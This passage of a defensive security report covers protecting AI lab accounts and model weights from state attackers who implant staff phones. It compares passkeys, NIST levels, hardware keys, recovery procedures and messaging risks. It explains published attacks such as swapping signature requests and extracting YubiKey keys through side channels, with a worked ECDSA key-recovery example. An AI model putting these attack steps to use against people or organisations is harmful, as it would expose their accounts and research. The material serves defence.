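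The same goes for codes and push approvals, so switching from one phone-based method to another does not stop an attacker with an implant on the phone from signing in. Switching can still limit how often and for how long the attacker can sign in.

### Synced, phone-bound and scanned passkeys

A passkey provider, such as Apple, Google or a password manager, can copy a passkey to all of a user's devices. This helps when someone loses a phone, but the key has to be able to leave the device. Büttner and Gruschka (2025) point out in *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* that secure hardware cannot isolate such a key, so malware on the device has a better chance of stealing it from memory.

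An attacker can also target the user's account with the passkey provider. Büttner and Gruschka conclude that the security of synced passkeys depends mainly on the provider, and they found that some providers ask only for a master password. If an implant captures that password, the attacker can download every passkey in the account to another computer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that develops the passkey standards, warns in a white paper that an organisation cannot tell when someone recovers a synced passkey from a provider. The lab would see only a valid signature from a registered key.

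Many providers also let users share passkeys with other people or export them to a file. Büttner and Gruschka consider both riskier than syncing. The owner can withdraw a shared passkey, but by then the recipient may have made a copy.

*QES-Backed Virtual FIDO2 Authenticators* (2026) proposes software that encrypts synced passkeys with a master key that only a separate hardware token and its PIN can unlock, so someone who steals the files or the cloud database cannot read them. But the security analysis assumes that malware cannot read protected memory. A kernel implant may be able to, so the design protects passkeys much better in storage than in use.

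A phone-bound passkey stays in the security chip that created it. Büttner and Gruschka judge it nearly impossible to extract the private key.

That advantage depends on the phone being clean at registration. Berladskyy and Aßmuth built an authenticator with altered software that creates keys the attacker already knows. An implant could similarly register a key made in software as if it came from the chip. Attestation helps because the server can require a valid attestation statement from an approved type of device. The WebAuthn response also indicates whether a passkey can be synced, but the FIDO Alliance warns that an organisation cannot trust this without attestation.

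An employee can also sign in on a laptop with a passkey stored on a phone. The laptop displays a QR code, the phone scans it, and the two devices connect over the internet. A Bluetooth signal confirms that they are close together. Temoshok and colleagues allow a range of up to 240 metres, the furthest they expect Bluetooth to reach. The phone then signs the challenge, and the laptop receives the session token. Büttner and Gruschka rate this method slower and more error-prone than using a passkey stored on the laptop.

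The Bluetooth check makes it harder for a distant attacker to trick someone into scanning a code for the attacker's own sign-in. Berladskyy and Aßmuth review an attack of this kind that needs no malware but requires the attacker to be within Bluetooth range and the victim to visit a fake page.

Scanning a code also keeps the session token off the phone. The phone's condition still matters even if the laptop is well protected, because the server checks a signature from the phone's key and has no independent proof that the laptop took part. An attacker who controls the phone can use the same key to open a session on a different computer.

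### NIST's assurance levels

The 2025 guidelines, numbered SP 800-63-4, define three authentication assurance levels (AALs). They bind US federal agencies, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily.

| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | One factor | Two factors | Two factors, including a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | Must be available | Required |
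| Keys that can be copied | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Explicit action by the user at each sign-in | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Longest time before signing in again | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours |

A factor is something the user knows, has or is, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Federal agencies must require phishing-resistant sign-in from their own staff even at AAL2.

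Synced passkeys can meet AAL2, and *Incorporating Syncable Authenticators Into NIST SP 800-63B* (Galluzzo, Temoshok and colleagues, 2024) allowed them before the 2025 revision. They cannot meet AAL3, however secure the provider is, because syncing a key requires exporting it and AAL3 prohibits exportable keys.

However, a phone can meet AAL3. Temoshok and colleagues treat a key in an embedded security chip as non-exportable if the main processor can neither extract the key nor reprogram the chip to release it. The chip must also pass government cryptographic testing.

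AAL3 gives strong assurance that an attacker cannot copy the key or use it through a false website, but much less assurance that the owner agreed to a particular signature. The rules require explicit action by the user, and their stated purpose is to make it harder for malware to use a key in secret. A face scan may not show intent, because the camera can see the owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so the rules require the user to press a button as well. But they allow a button on the screen, and an implant that controls the phone's software can simulate a tap on it.

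Temoshok and colleagues give better advice elsewhere in the guidelines, where they list hardware authenticators that need a physical action among the defences against a compromised device. They also recommend checking that the device is free of malware, and using devices with trusted input and display, to stop malware from eavesdropping on a sign-in. But a phone can qualify for AAL3 without a display that the security chip controls, so a lab that requires only AAL3 may still end up trusting its employees' phones.

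| Method | Can an attacker still use it after the implant is gone? | Resists phishing | Highest NIST level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | No, unless the attacker can intercept messages | No | AAL2, restricted |
| Authenticator app code | Yes, with a copied seed | No | AAL2 |
| Push with a plain approve button | Yes, if the app's key was copied | No | No longer accepted |
| Push with number matching | Yes, if the app's key was copied | No | AAL2 |
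| Synced passkey | Yes, with a copied key | Yes | AAL2 |
| Passkey in the phone's chip | No | Yes | AAL3, if the chip qualifies |

The levels for codes and push approvals assume that the employee also uses a password or another second factor.

### A passkey behind a face scan

Suppose a researcher has a passkey locked in the phone's security chip. The chip signs only after a face scan, and only once per scan. An implant controls the kernel but cannot extract the key or fake the researcher's face, so it waits for the researcher's next scan.

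The researcher opens the lab's sign-in page and scans their face with the phone. The phone's chip receives the matching scan and a hash to sign. It cannot determine from the hash whose session the signature will open, so the implant can replace the hash with one from a sign-in that the attacker has started. The researcher's own attempt then fails, but they will probably assume that the phone misread their face and scan again, which lets them in as usual.

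If the researcher signs in on the phone itself, the attacker may not need to interfere with the sign-in. The implant can let it finish and then copy the session token. A face scan before each signature does not protect a token that the server has already issued.

The chip and the scan still make the attack harder. The implant has to be running when the researcher signs in, and each extra signature requires another scan. If sign-ins fail every day, somebody may investigate. The lab's records may also show two sessions starting within seconds of each other, perhaps from different networks.

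But the attacker would not have to wait long, because AAL3 requires a new sign-in at least every 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes of inactivity. These limits make a stolen session token less useful, but they also give the attacker several sign-ins a day to exploit through an implant on the phone.

One signature may be enough to give an attacker lasting access. If the sign-in gives access to the account's settings, the attacker can register their own passkey, which Berladskyy and Aßmuth note keeps working after the victim changes the password. Temoshok and colleagues require that the user be notified by a separate route whenever someone adds a sign-in method. If the notice goes to an email account that the researcher reads on the same phone, the implant could delete it before the researcher sees it.

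A passkey in the phone's security chip is the best of the phone-based methods, but the lab still has to trust the phone. To avoid that, the researcher would need to see the request on a screen and approve it with a button, both outside the control of the phone's main software.

### Whether phone passkeys are good enough for most staff

Many security professionals would consider this case too unusual to guide a whole company's sign-in policy. Phishing is far more common than spyware on phones. Berladskyy and Aßmuth cite an industry count of 892,494 phishing attacks in the third quarter of 2025. They also reviewed the published attacks on passkeys, built two of their own, and concluded that all of them take substantial effort. None worked remotely unless the attacker had already compromised the victim's system.

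A security reference from the FIDO Alliance (2022) separates scalable attacks, in which each extra target takes almost no effort, from one-off attacks on a single user. Phishing is scalable, and passkeys largely stop it. An attacker who has to break into each phone has to choose targets, and most employees are not worth that effort.

Büttner and Gruschka found that every type of passkey also offers more usability benefits than passwords. An employee who loses a phone can often recover a synced passkey without help. When employees find a method tiresome, they work around it or ask for exceptions, which can be worse than the risk the method was meant to remove.

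These arguments are convincing for an employee whose account cannot lead to the weights. If the lab is choosing between phone passkeys now and hardware keys later, it should turn on the passkeys. They are a large improvement on codes and push approvals, even against implants if the key is in the chip.

The arguments are much weaker for anyone with a route to the weights. The finding that attacks require first compromising the victim's system is not reassuring here, because the attacker can do that. The distinction between scalable and one-off attacks has also become less clear. Coruna and DarkSword infected phones through web pages, and a state can reuse its tools cheaply. A phone infection still costs more than a phishing email, but a state that wants the weights can easily afford it.

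Who counts as "most staff" should therefore depend on what a person's account can reach, and job titles are a poor guide to that. For example, a help-desk worker who can reset a researcher's sign-in has a route to the weights that a senior researcher working only on published models may lack.

The FIDO Alliance white paper divides access by application. In its example, an employee signs in to a laptop with a synced passkey but needs a device-bound one for an application restricted to certain staff. A lab could similarly require a separate hardware key for anything connected to the weights. It would have to prevent anyone from using the everyday passkey to register a new key for the restricted systems. NIST requires a user who adds a sign-in method to first sign in at the assurance level where they will use it, or at the highest level the account already supports if that is lower.

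The same white paper advises organisations to revoke every credential on a compromised device, whichever provider holds it. This is workable for most thefts and ordinary malware, but it depends on somebody discovering the compromise, and the implants on Kaspersky managers' phones went unnoticed for years.

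## Hardware security keys and sign-in without a phone

A hardware security key is a small device, usually with a USB connector, that holds private keys for signing in. The employee plugs it into a laptop and touches it to sign in. It uses WebAuthn, as a passkey on a phone does. But it does not open web pages, receive messages or run apps that its owner installs, so implants cannot reach it in the ways they reach phones.

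### Touch, PIN and attestation

A security key signs only after someone touches it. W3C calls this a test of user presence, which shows that a person is at the key but not which person. Malware on the laptop can request a signature but cannot touch the key, whereas an implant on a phone can simulate a tap on the screen.

The PIN stops a thief from using a stolen key. The security key checks the PIN itself and sends the server only confirmation that the check succeeded. With most keys, the employee types the PIN on the laptop, where malware could record it, but an attacker would still need the key and someone to touch it.

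Attestation proves to the lab which model of security key an employee is registering. The manufacturer puts an attestation key and a matching certificate in each device. When an employee registers the device, it signs the new public key with the attestation key. The lab's server checks that signature against the manufacturer's certificate and can refuse any model not on its approved list.

*Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues) describes the design, which Google deployed and the FIDO Alliance standardised. The paper recommends that a whole production batch share one attestation key, so that websites cannot use the attestation key to track individual owners. This attestation therefore does not prove that a device is the one the lab handed out, because an impostor can buy the same model. A lab that wants to be sure can register each security key itself before giving it to the employee.

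Security keys also have no screen. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that a clever attacker could change the details of what the owner approves, although someone must still touch the key. Malware that controls the laptop can swap the employee's sign-in request for the attacker's, much as an implant on a phone can swap the request that a face scan approves. With a hardware key, the lab no longer has to trust the phone, but it still has to trust the computer the key is plugged into.

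### What an implant loses

If a researcher's account accepts only a hardware key, and the researcher uses that key only with a work laptop, an implant on the researcher's phone has no code seed or passkey to copy. It may find a saved password, but the password no longer opens the account. The attacker also gains nothing by making the phone produce a code, approve a request or sign a challenge, because the server accepts none of these from the phone.

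The attacker can still listen to the room, read messages and send new ones in the researcher's name. The phone's location may also show where the key is, which would help someone steal it.

No published trial has tested hardware keys against phones with implants. The case for the keys relies on how they work and on field evidence about phishing.

### Google's rollout and the attack on Cloudflare

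The oldest large deployment with published figures is Google's. Its employees had used one-time codes, mostly from USB devices, although Security Boulevard's *Google Security Keys Neutralized Employee Phishing* (2018) notes that before 2017 they also used codes from a phone app. Lang and colleagues tracked the switch to security keys in 2014 and 2015, and report that more than 50,000 employees received them. In a two-day sample, 3 per cent of sign-ins with codes failed, while none with security keys did. There were also fewer support requests for keys throughout.

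These figures show that a large company can make the switch, but they do not measure how many attacks it prevented. Lang and colleagues concede that this benefit is hard to quantify because it consists of things that did not happen. HotHardware's *Google Leverages Hardware Security Keys To Protect Employees From Phishing Scams* later reported that 85,000 staff had keys and that no accounts had been compromised since the rollout. That is impressive for a company of Google's size, but the report had no comparison group, and the claim covers only compromises that Google detected.

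Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, recounts that in July 2022 at least 76 of its employees received phishing text messages within a minute, on personal and work phones. The messages linked to a copy of the company's sign-in page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page immediately sent the attacker whatever people typed and also asked for a one-time code.

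Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried them on the real sign-in page and failed each time because Cloudflare required a hardware key for every application. Staff began reporting the messages within a minute or so. Cloudflare reset the three passwords 47 minutes later, cancelled the employees' sessions and scanned their devices.

Twilio, a communications company targeted by the same attacker, announced on 8 August that a phishing attack had compromised it. Cloudflare does not describe how Twilio's staff signed in, so the two cases are not a controlled comparison. Cloudflare also sells some of the other products it credits with helping. But its sign-in records show attempts with the correct password that failed at the hardware key step, which is fairly direct evidence that the key blocked the attacker.

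The attacker in 2022 sent messages to phones but did not take them over. An implant on the phones would have made the passwords easier to get, but it would not have produced the missing security key signature.

### Security keys at AI labs

The leading labs already use hardware keys. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists sign-in with hardware keys among the company's access controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request. Anthropic names employee phones among the devices attackers might compromise, but says that state programmes specifically targeting the company are outside the scope of these protections.

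OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, calls YubiKeys "a standard part of how we protect OpenAI employees" in an announcement by Yubico, which makes the keys. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* adds that OpenAI also uses them to protect its infrastructure. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends phishing-resistant sign-in generally and gives security keys as an example of the extra protection that privileged parts of a network need.

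These statements don't show whether a lab has stopped trusting employees' phones. The phrase "a standard part" would still be accurate if a lab used text messages as a fallback for employees who lose their keys, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its recovery procedure for staff.

OpenAI has been more specific about how its customers sign in. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting that requires passkeys or security keys, turns off passwords and shortens sessions. It also turns off recovery by email and text message, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September 2026 individual members of OpenAI's programme for security researchers have had to use this setting with a hardware-backed passkey or lose access to the more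 capable models. A lab that requires this of outsiders who query a model should require at least as much of employees who can reach its weights.

The failures Yubico disclosed in 2026 were in software around the keys. In April, Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2026-01* (2026) reported a flaw in Windows tools for managing keys that could let an attacker run code by placing a malicious file in the right folder. A month later, Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2026-02* (2026) reported a worse flaw in a library that servers use to check sign-ins. In some set-ups, a person with an account on a service could sign in as another user who had not yet registered a key. A lab therefore has to patch its sign-in servers promptly and should not leave accounts without a registered key.

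### Physical attacks on keys

A thief who copies the private key from a security key can sign in without the device. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to copy the private key from YubiKey 5 series devices, using a flaw in a chip maker's software that went unnoticed through 14 years and about 80 security certifications.

The device signs with a method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a secret random number k and calculates

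s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where d is the private key, h is the hash of the message, N is a fixed public number and r is a number derived from k. The signature consists of r and s. Rearranging the formula gives

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The attacker knows everything on the right except k, so a single leaked k reveals the private key. As a toy example, suppose N = 101, h = 40, r = 30 and s = 5, and the attacker learns that k = 9. Then ks − h is 5. Dividing by 30 here means multiplying by 64, because 30 × 64 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. 5 × 64 is 320, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 101, so the private key is 17. Real keys use numbers of about 77 digits, but the algebra is the same.

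The time the chip took to calculate k⁻¹ depended on secret values, and Roche recovered k from the chip's electromagnetic signals.

The attacker needs the device for a few minutes, has to open its case and must return it before the owner misses it. The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but considers it unnecessary. The analysis afterwards took about 24 hours, and Roche expects that more engineering could cut it to less than one hour. An earlier attack by the same laboratory, on Google's Titan key, required about ten hours with the device.

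Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the problem as moderate. The attacker may also need the account's password, and needs the PIN if the key was registered with a strict PIN requirement. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not affected, but owners of older keys cannot update the firmware, so the only complete fix is to replace the key. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks, so it does not depend on one laboratory's unusual skill.

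The price is trivial for a state, and an OC4 operation includes specialists in physical work. An implant on the owner's phone could help them by supplying a saved password and showing when the owner is away from the key. Each theft still requires someone near the target who might get caught, which makes it much riskier than sending an invisible message. The server may also detect a copy, because security keys count their signatures. If the copy signs in a few times, the original's next count may be lower than the last one the server recorded.

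The flaw also weakens attestation. Yubico warns that an attacker could extract the attestation key and make a fake device that passes as a genuine YubiKey of an affected version. The attacker could use any affected device bought from a shop, without stealing an employee's key. A lab should replace affected keys and remove those versions from its approved list.

### A key tapped against an implanted phone

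Many security keys have a short-range radio so that they work with phones. If a researcher holds the key against a compromised phone to check work email, the attacker's implant can send the key a challenge from the attacker's own sign-in. The key signs it because the site address is correct and the researcher is holding the key against the phone. The researcher probably also types the key's PIN on the phone, so the attacker gets that too.

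Sophos' *Google Titan security keys hacked by French researchers* explains that connecting a security key to an infected computer or phone does not expose the secrets inside it, so the attacker does not get the private key. But one signature can still lead to lasting access, as it can with a passkey on the phone.

The sign-in server has to refuse sessions from phones for any account that can reach the weights. This requires a separate check of the device, because attestation identifies the security key, not the device it is connected to. Buying keys without a radio helps only a little, since a USB-C key also fits many phones. Telling staff not to use their keys with phones is not enough, because people forget when they are in a hurry.

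### Stolen sessions and sessions bound to a device

A security key protects only the moment of sign-in. Anyone who later copies the session token, usually a browser cookie, can use the session without the key. If a researcher never signs in to work accounts on their phone, an implant there has no work session tokens to steal. The tokens are still on the laptop, and on any phone that the lab has mistakenly allowed to sign in.

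Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system. Google's answer is to make the copies expire quickly:

1. When the employee signs in, the browser has the computer's security chip create a key pair for that session. The private key cannot leave the chip.
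2. The server stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. Before the cookie expires, the browser proves that it still has access to the private key, and the server issues a new cookie.

Suppose a service's ordinary cookies last 12 hours and its device-bound cookies last ten minutes. A thief who copies an ordinary cookie just after sign-in can use it from another computer for nearly 12 hours. A copied device-bound cookie stops working within ten minutes, and the thief cannot renew it.

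Google made Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the feature was on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft but give no figure.

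Lang and colleagues distinguish between duplicating a session on another computer and riding it, which means using it from the owner's computer. Device binding largely prevents duplication, but malware on the laptop can still ride a session by sending requests through the employee's browser while the laptop's own chip renews the cookie.

Binding a session to a computer also doesn't help when the attacker opened the session. If the attacker gets a security key to sign for a sign-in on the attacker's computer, the session is bound to that computer. Ackerman and colleagues were still developing two features that would help. One would tie a session to a trusted key that existed before the sign-in. The other would extend the binding across single sign-on, in which one sign-in page opens sessions on many services. Most companies use single sign-on, so in the meantime a lab has to check whether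 each service behind its sign-in page protects its own cookies.

### Registering a key as someone else

An attacker who can add their own security key to a researcher's account does not need to steal the researcher's key. The risk is greatest before the account has a hardware key, because NIST guidelines let a user add one after signing in at the highest assurance level the account already supports. If a new employee's account has only a password and a phone code, an attacker with an implant on the phone can use them to register a hardware key, which the server will then accept as strong authentication.

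NIST also allows a user to add a sign-in method on a second device by copying a code from one device to the other. The code works once and for at most ten minutes, and the lab must not send it by email. NIST acknowledges that an attacker could trick the user into entering or handing over the code. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (Sakimura, 2025) also examines how this step could lead to account hijacking. A lab can avoid this risk for accounts near the weights by turning off remote registration. New employees would receive their keys in person and register them on a lab-owned computer before their accounts gain any access.

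### Recovery by phone number, email or help desk

NIST's *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, part of its older guidance, already identified account recovery as a common weak point. The 2025 rules recognise four ways to recover an account:

- a code that the user saved offline at enrolment
- a code that the service sends by post, email, text message or phone call
- a code that it sends to a trusted associate
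- a repeat of the original identity check

An organisation may also add its own method, such as a conversation with a support agent, if it analyses and documents the risk.

An implant on the phone can read a code sent there by text or email, or a saved code that the user photographed. If the code goes to a colleague instead, its security depends on the colleague's phone. A help-desk call is also unsafe if the agent verifies the caller by asking questions whose answers are in the employee's messages, or by calling back on the number in the staff directory.

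An account can meet the highest sign-in level, AAL3, and still allow these weak recovery routes. NIST sets the same recovery requirements for AAL3 accounts as for AAL2 accounts, unless the owner went through the strictest identity check at enrolment. In that case, the organisation must compare the person's face or fingerprint with one it collected in person. A lab could therefore buy the best keys available, pass an AAL3 audit and still rely on employees' phones for account recovery.

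Enrolment, recovery and emergency access must be at least as secure as normal sign-in, because an attacker can choose which route to use.

| Route | Version that breaks the rule | Version that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| First key | A registration link sent to personal email | Registration in person on a lab computer |
| Additional key | A password and a text-message code | Sign-in with an existing key, and a notice to the security team |
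| Lost key | A code by text or email, or a help-desk call | A spare key or an in-person check |
| Reset by an administrator | One help-desk worker who signs in with a phone | Two staff members who sign in with hardware keys |
| Emergency | A shared password that bypasses the key | Sealed keys in an office safe that two people must open |

Strict recovery locks people out and makes them press for exceptions, but spare keys reduce lockouts considerably. Google gave each employee about two keys. Suppose 300 employees each have a 5 per cent chance of losing a given key in a year. The lab should expect 15 lockouts a year with one key each, and fewer than one with two keys and independent losses, since 300 × 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.75. The losses are independent only if employees keep their keys apart, because a thief could otherwise take both in one bag.

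### Recovery with spare keys and in-person checks

NIST notes that leaving a compromised key active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. A lab's phone-free procedure can therefore accept a report of a lost key on weak evidence, as long as it requires strong evidence before registering a new one.

1. The employee reports the loss by any available means, including a borrowed phone. The security desk, which is open at all hours, disables the key and ends every open session.
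2. An employee who has a spare signs in with it on a work computer, removes the lost key from the account and collects a new spare.
3. An employee without a spare goes to an office. A security officer compares the employee's face and identity document with the record from when the lab hired them, and a colleague who knows the employee confirms who they are.
4. A second officer approves the recovery after signing in with their own hardware key.
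5. The employee registers two new keys on a lab computer in the same room, and the server checks their attestation.
6. The lab notifies the employee's manager and the security team through work systems, and posts a letter to the employee's home.
7. The security team reviews what the account has done since the employee last saw the key, and holds back access to the weights until it has finished.

NIST requires a postal notice when someone recovers an AAL3 account, and an implant cannot delete a letter. The check in step 3 relies on the hiring record, so it can show that the same person has come back but not that they originally applied under a false identity.

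An employer can support sign-in without a phone more easily than a consumer service can, because it has offices where people who recognise an employee can help restore access. OpenAI's support staff cannot meet millions of users in person, so under its strictest setting they do not help a user who loses every security key and recovery key.

### A lost key abroad on a Saturday

Suppose a researcher with access to the weights takes only one security key to a conference. On Saturday, the bag holding the key and the work laptop disappears. The nearest office is a flight away, and the researcher had planned to check a running experiment on Sunday.

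The researcher borrows a phone and calls the security desk, which disables the key and ends the sessions. Restoring access is harder, because the quick methods all rely on information that a phone implant could give an attacker. The attacker can read a code sent by text. Months of recordings from the researcher's phone would help the attacker fake a video call convincingly, and the researcher's messages contain the answers to most personal questions. The lab could send a new key by courier, but a state might intercept the parcel, and the lab would still not know who had opened it.

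The lab should therefore restore access only once the researcher reaches an office, or once two authorised colleagues who know the researcher bring new keys and carry out the check in person. A colleague with separate access can look after the experiment. Even a temporary email account is risky, because an attacker who is given one can use it to ask for more if the help desk or other staff act on requests from it.

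If the experiment is too important to delay and nobody else can run it, the lab has a staffing problem that would also arise if the researcher fell ill. It should train a second person rather than make an exception to the sign-in rules. It could also have prevented the lockout by requiring staff to travel with two keys, carried separately, or by suspending their access to the weights during the trip.

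If the hotel finds the bag on Sunday with the key still inside, the researcher will want the help desk to reactivate the key. The help desk should refuse, because somebody had the key for a day and the attack on older YubiKeys needed only a few minutes.

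## Separate work devices, chat and email

A hardware key stops an attacker from signing in with an employee's phone. But if the employee reads work chat and email on that phone, an implant can read them too, without signing in. A lab therefore has to decide what work, if any, its staff may do on phones.

### Four arrangements

A lab can let staff install work apps on their own phones, put those apps in a managed work profile, issue separate work phones, or block work access from all phones.

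| Arrangement | What an implant on the personal phone reaches | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal phone with work apps | All chat, email and files that the apps can open, and their session tokens | Cancel sessions |
| Personal phone with a managed work profile | The same, if the implant controls the kernel | Require updates and a screen lock, and wipe the profile |
| Employer-owned work phone | Nearby sound, and whatever colleagues send to the personal phone | Choose the apps, force updates and inspect the phone |
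| No work access from any phone | The same as with a work phone | Refuse every phone at sign-in |

If an employee has work apps on a personal phone, an attacker who compromises it can get much more than the phone stores. Workplace chat services such as Slack keep a searchable archive of messages on a server. An implant on the phone can use the app's session to search that archive, including messages sent years before the employee bought the phone.

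A work profile is a separate compartment on an Android phone, with its own apps and storage. Android promises on its product page to protect work data "even if there are compromised apps on the personal profile". That promise is reasonable for an ordinary malicious app, because the kernel refuses requests for work files that come from the personal side. Stratix's *Android Enterprise BYOD Data Sheet* (2023) confirms that the kernel enforces the separation across processes, memory and storage.

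An implant that controls the kernel can switch off this check. Encrypting the profile does not help while the employee is using it, because the phone has to decrypt work data to display it. iPhones can also separate work apps from personal ones, but that separation depends on the kernel too.

Sheridan (2017), in *New Attack Threatens Android For Work Security*, reported that an early version of the profile was also vulnerable to an "app-in-the-middle" attack that put business data at risk.

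A work profile also prevents the employer from seeing the personal side of the phone. Employees want this privacy and, according to Stratix, often ask what their employer can see. But an implant is likely to arrive through a personal message or website, where the lab cannot look for it. Remote wiping is also unreliable, since the command has to go through software that the implant controls. A work profile is still useful when an employee loses a phone, installs a bad app or leaves the company.

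Issuing work phones keeps work data off personal phones, as long as staff don't put it there. Someone with two phones will eventually answer a colleague on the wrong one, and a team with a group chat on a personal messaging app will end up discussing work in it.

Allowing no work access from phones is the safest arrangement, and a lab should require it for anyone whose account can reach the weights. If an engineer has to respond to a fault at night, the lab can send an alert to their personal phone telling them to open their work laptop, with no details, link or approve button. An attacker who reads the alert learns that something broke, and one who forges it can only make an engineer check their laptop unnecessarily.

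### Where end-to-end encryption stops

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's app encrypts a message so that only the recipients' devices can decrypt it. The phone networks and the messaging company cannot read the message, so the encryption is valuable protection against a state that taps networks. After hackers linked to the Chinese government targeted telecommunications companies, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), urged senior officials to use end-to-end encryption consistently and to assume that an attacker could intercept or alter anything their phones sent.

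Encryption stops protecting a message when the recipient's phone decrypts it. An implant on that phone can then copy the text from memory, the screen or the app's message history, and an implant on the sender's phone can copy it before encryption.

*State-backed spyware attacks are targeting Signal and WhatsApp users, CISA warns* (Cluley, 2025) describes an alert about attackers who target phones instead of trying to crack the apps' encryption. In another tactic from the same alert, a malicious QR code links the victim's account to the attacker's device (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). The encryption still works, but the attacker's device now receives the messages too. An implant could also set up such a link, so staff should check the list of linked devices in their messaging apps, preferably from a device other than the suspect phone.

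A group chat is exposed if any one member's phone is compromised, however careful the others are. If each phone independently has a 1 per cent chance of picking up an implant in a year, a group of 20 has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one compromised phone that year.

Disappearing messages help somewhat. If a group deletes its messages after a week, an implant that runs for one day gets about a week of conversation instead of several years. But an implant that stays on the phone can copy each message as it arrives. Deletion also removes records that the lab's investigators might need, so it suits informal conversation better than decisions about access.

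### Credentials, links, names and impersonation

Work messages may contain passwords and access keys that people pasted in to save time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to the code-hosting service GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password or key. No comparable figure exists for chat, but people probably take less care there because nobody checks their messages the way colleagues review code before accepting it.

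A leaked access key can be worse than a leaked employee password. Programs use access keys to connect to each other, and a program cannot touch a hardware security key, so the server often accepts the access key alone. An attacker who finds an access key in a researcher's chat may get around the sign-in protections on the researcher's account. The lab should keep access keys in a dedicated store that issues short-lived ones, scan chat and email for any that staff paste there, and cancel those it finds.

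Links in messages can open shared documents or reveal the names of the lab's internal systems. A thread in which someone asks for access to a model also shows who has access, who approves requests and what reasons they accept, and a recruiter could use it to choose whom to approach.

The attacker can also send messages as the researcher in an existing thread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that remote work removes the informal checks that might catch such a message, such as asking a colleague whether they sent it.

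If an administrator grants access because a manager replied "approved" in chat, the lab is relying on the security of the manager's phone, however strong the lab's sign-in system is. Staff can discuss a request in chat, but the approver should sign off in a system that requires their hardware key and blocks access from phones.

### Slack and GitHub at OpenAI

Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had previously kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The story, published by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said some employees worried that a motivated attacker could find crucial information on those platforms. OpenAI also stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects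 unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

OpenAI replied that it has restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five sources agreed. The company said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights. One source said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

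If OpenAI's reply is accurate, an attacker who could read its Slack and main repository would not have found the weights there, but might still have found algorithmic insights, details of a model's architecture and the names of people worth targeting. The sources are anonymous and mostly describe past practice, and the story does not establish how much of this material employees could open on their phones. It does illustrate that a phone exposes more when the lab shares information widely. If everyone can search everything, an implant on a junior employee's phone is as useful to an attacker as one on a senior researcher's.

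Internal AI tools make searching easier still. According to a court filing cited by AsiaOne, the engineer charged over the hidden recorder at OpenAI used an internal AI tool to find out which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The engineer had legitimate access, but if staff can use such a tool on their phones, an attacker could ask it the same questions through an implant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant may have wider access than the person using it, and so reveal documents that person could not open directly. A lab should limit the assistant to what its user is allowed to see and keep it off phones.

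### RAND's ladder for phones and messages

RAND's 2026 report gives rules for phones and messages that become stricter as attackers become more capable. Its levels use the same five attacker classes as the levels for model weights.

| Insight level | Meant to stop | Phones | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Device management on every phone that opens systems containing insights | No sensitive insights by text message, personal email or unmanaged apps |
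| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No personal devices for AI research | No email on phones, or only through an approved app |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | Hardened modes on any phone used for work involving insights | No storing or sharing insights through mobile messaging apps, even encrypted ones |

With device management at the second level, the lab can enforce encryption, screen locks and updates, and can wipe a lost device. This is a sensible minimum, but it depends largely on the phone's own status reports, which an implant in the kernel can falsify.

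At the third level, the ban on personal devices applies even if remote access is technically possible. For email on iPhones specifically, RAND prefers an approved third-party app to the built-in one. A separate app can enforce the lab's rules about attachments and copying, but an implant can read its screen as easily as any other app's.

RAND's fourth level is the first designed to defend against the attackers most likely to use a zero-click implant. Its messaging rule accounts for the fact that encryption does not protect a message on a compromised phone. At the fifth level, staff may discuss protected insights only in approved secure environments.

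These security levels protect algorithmic insights. A lab first meets the level it has chosen for its weights, then adds the measures for insights. The two levels can differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that targets level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights.

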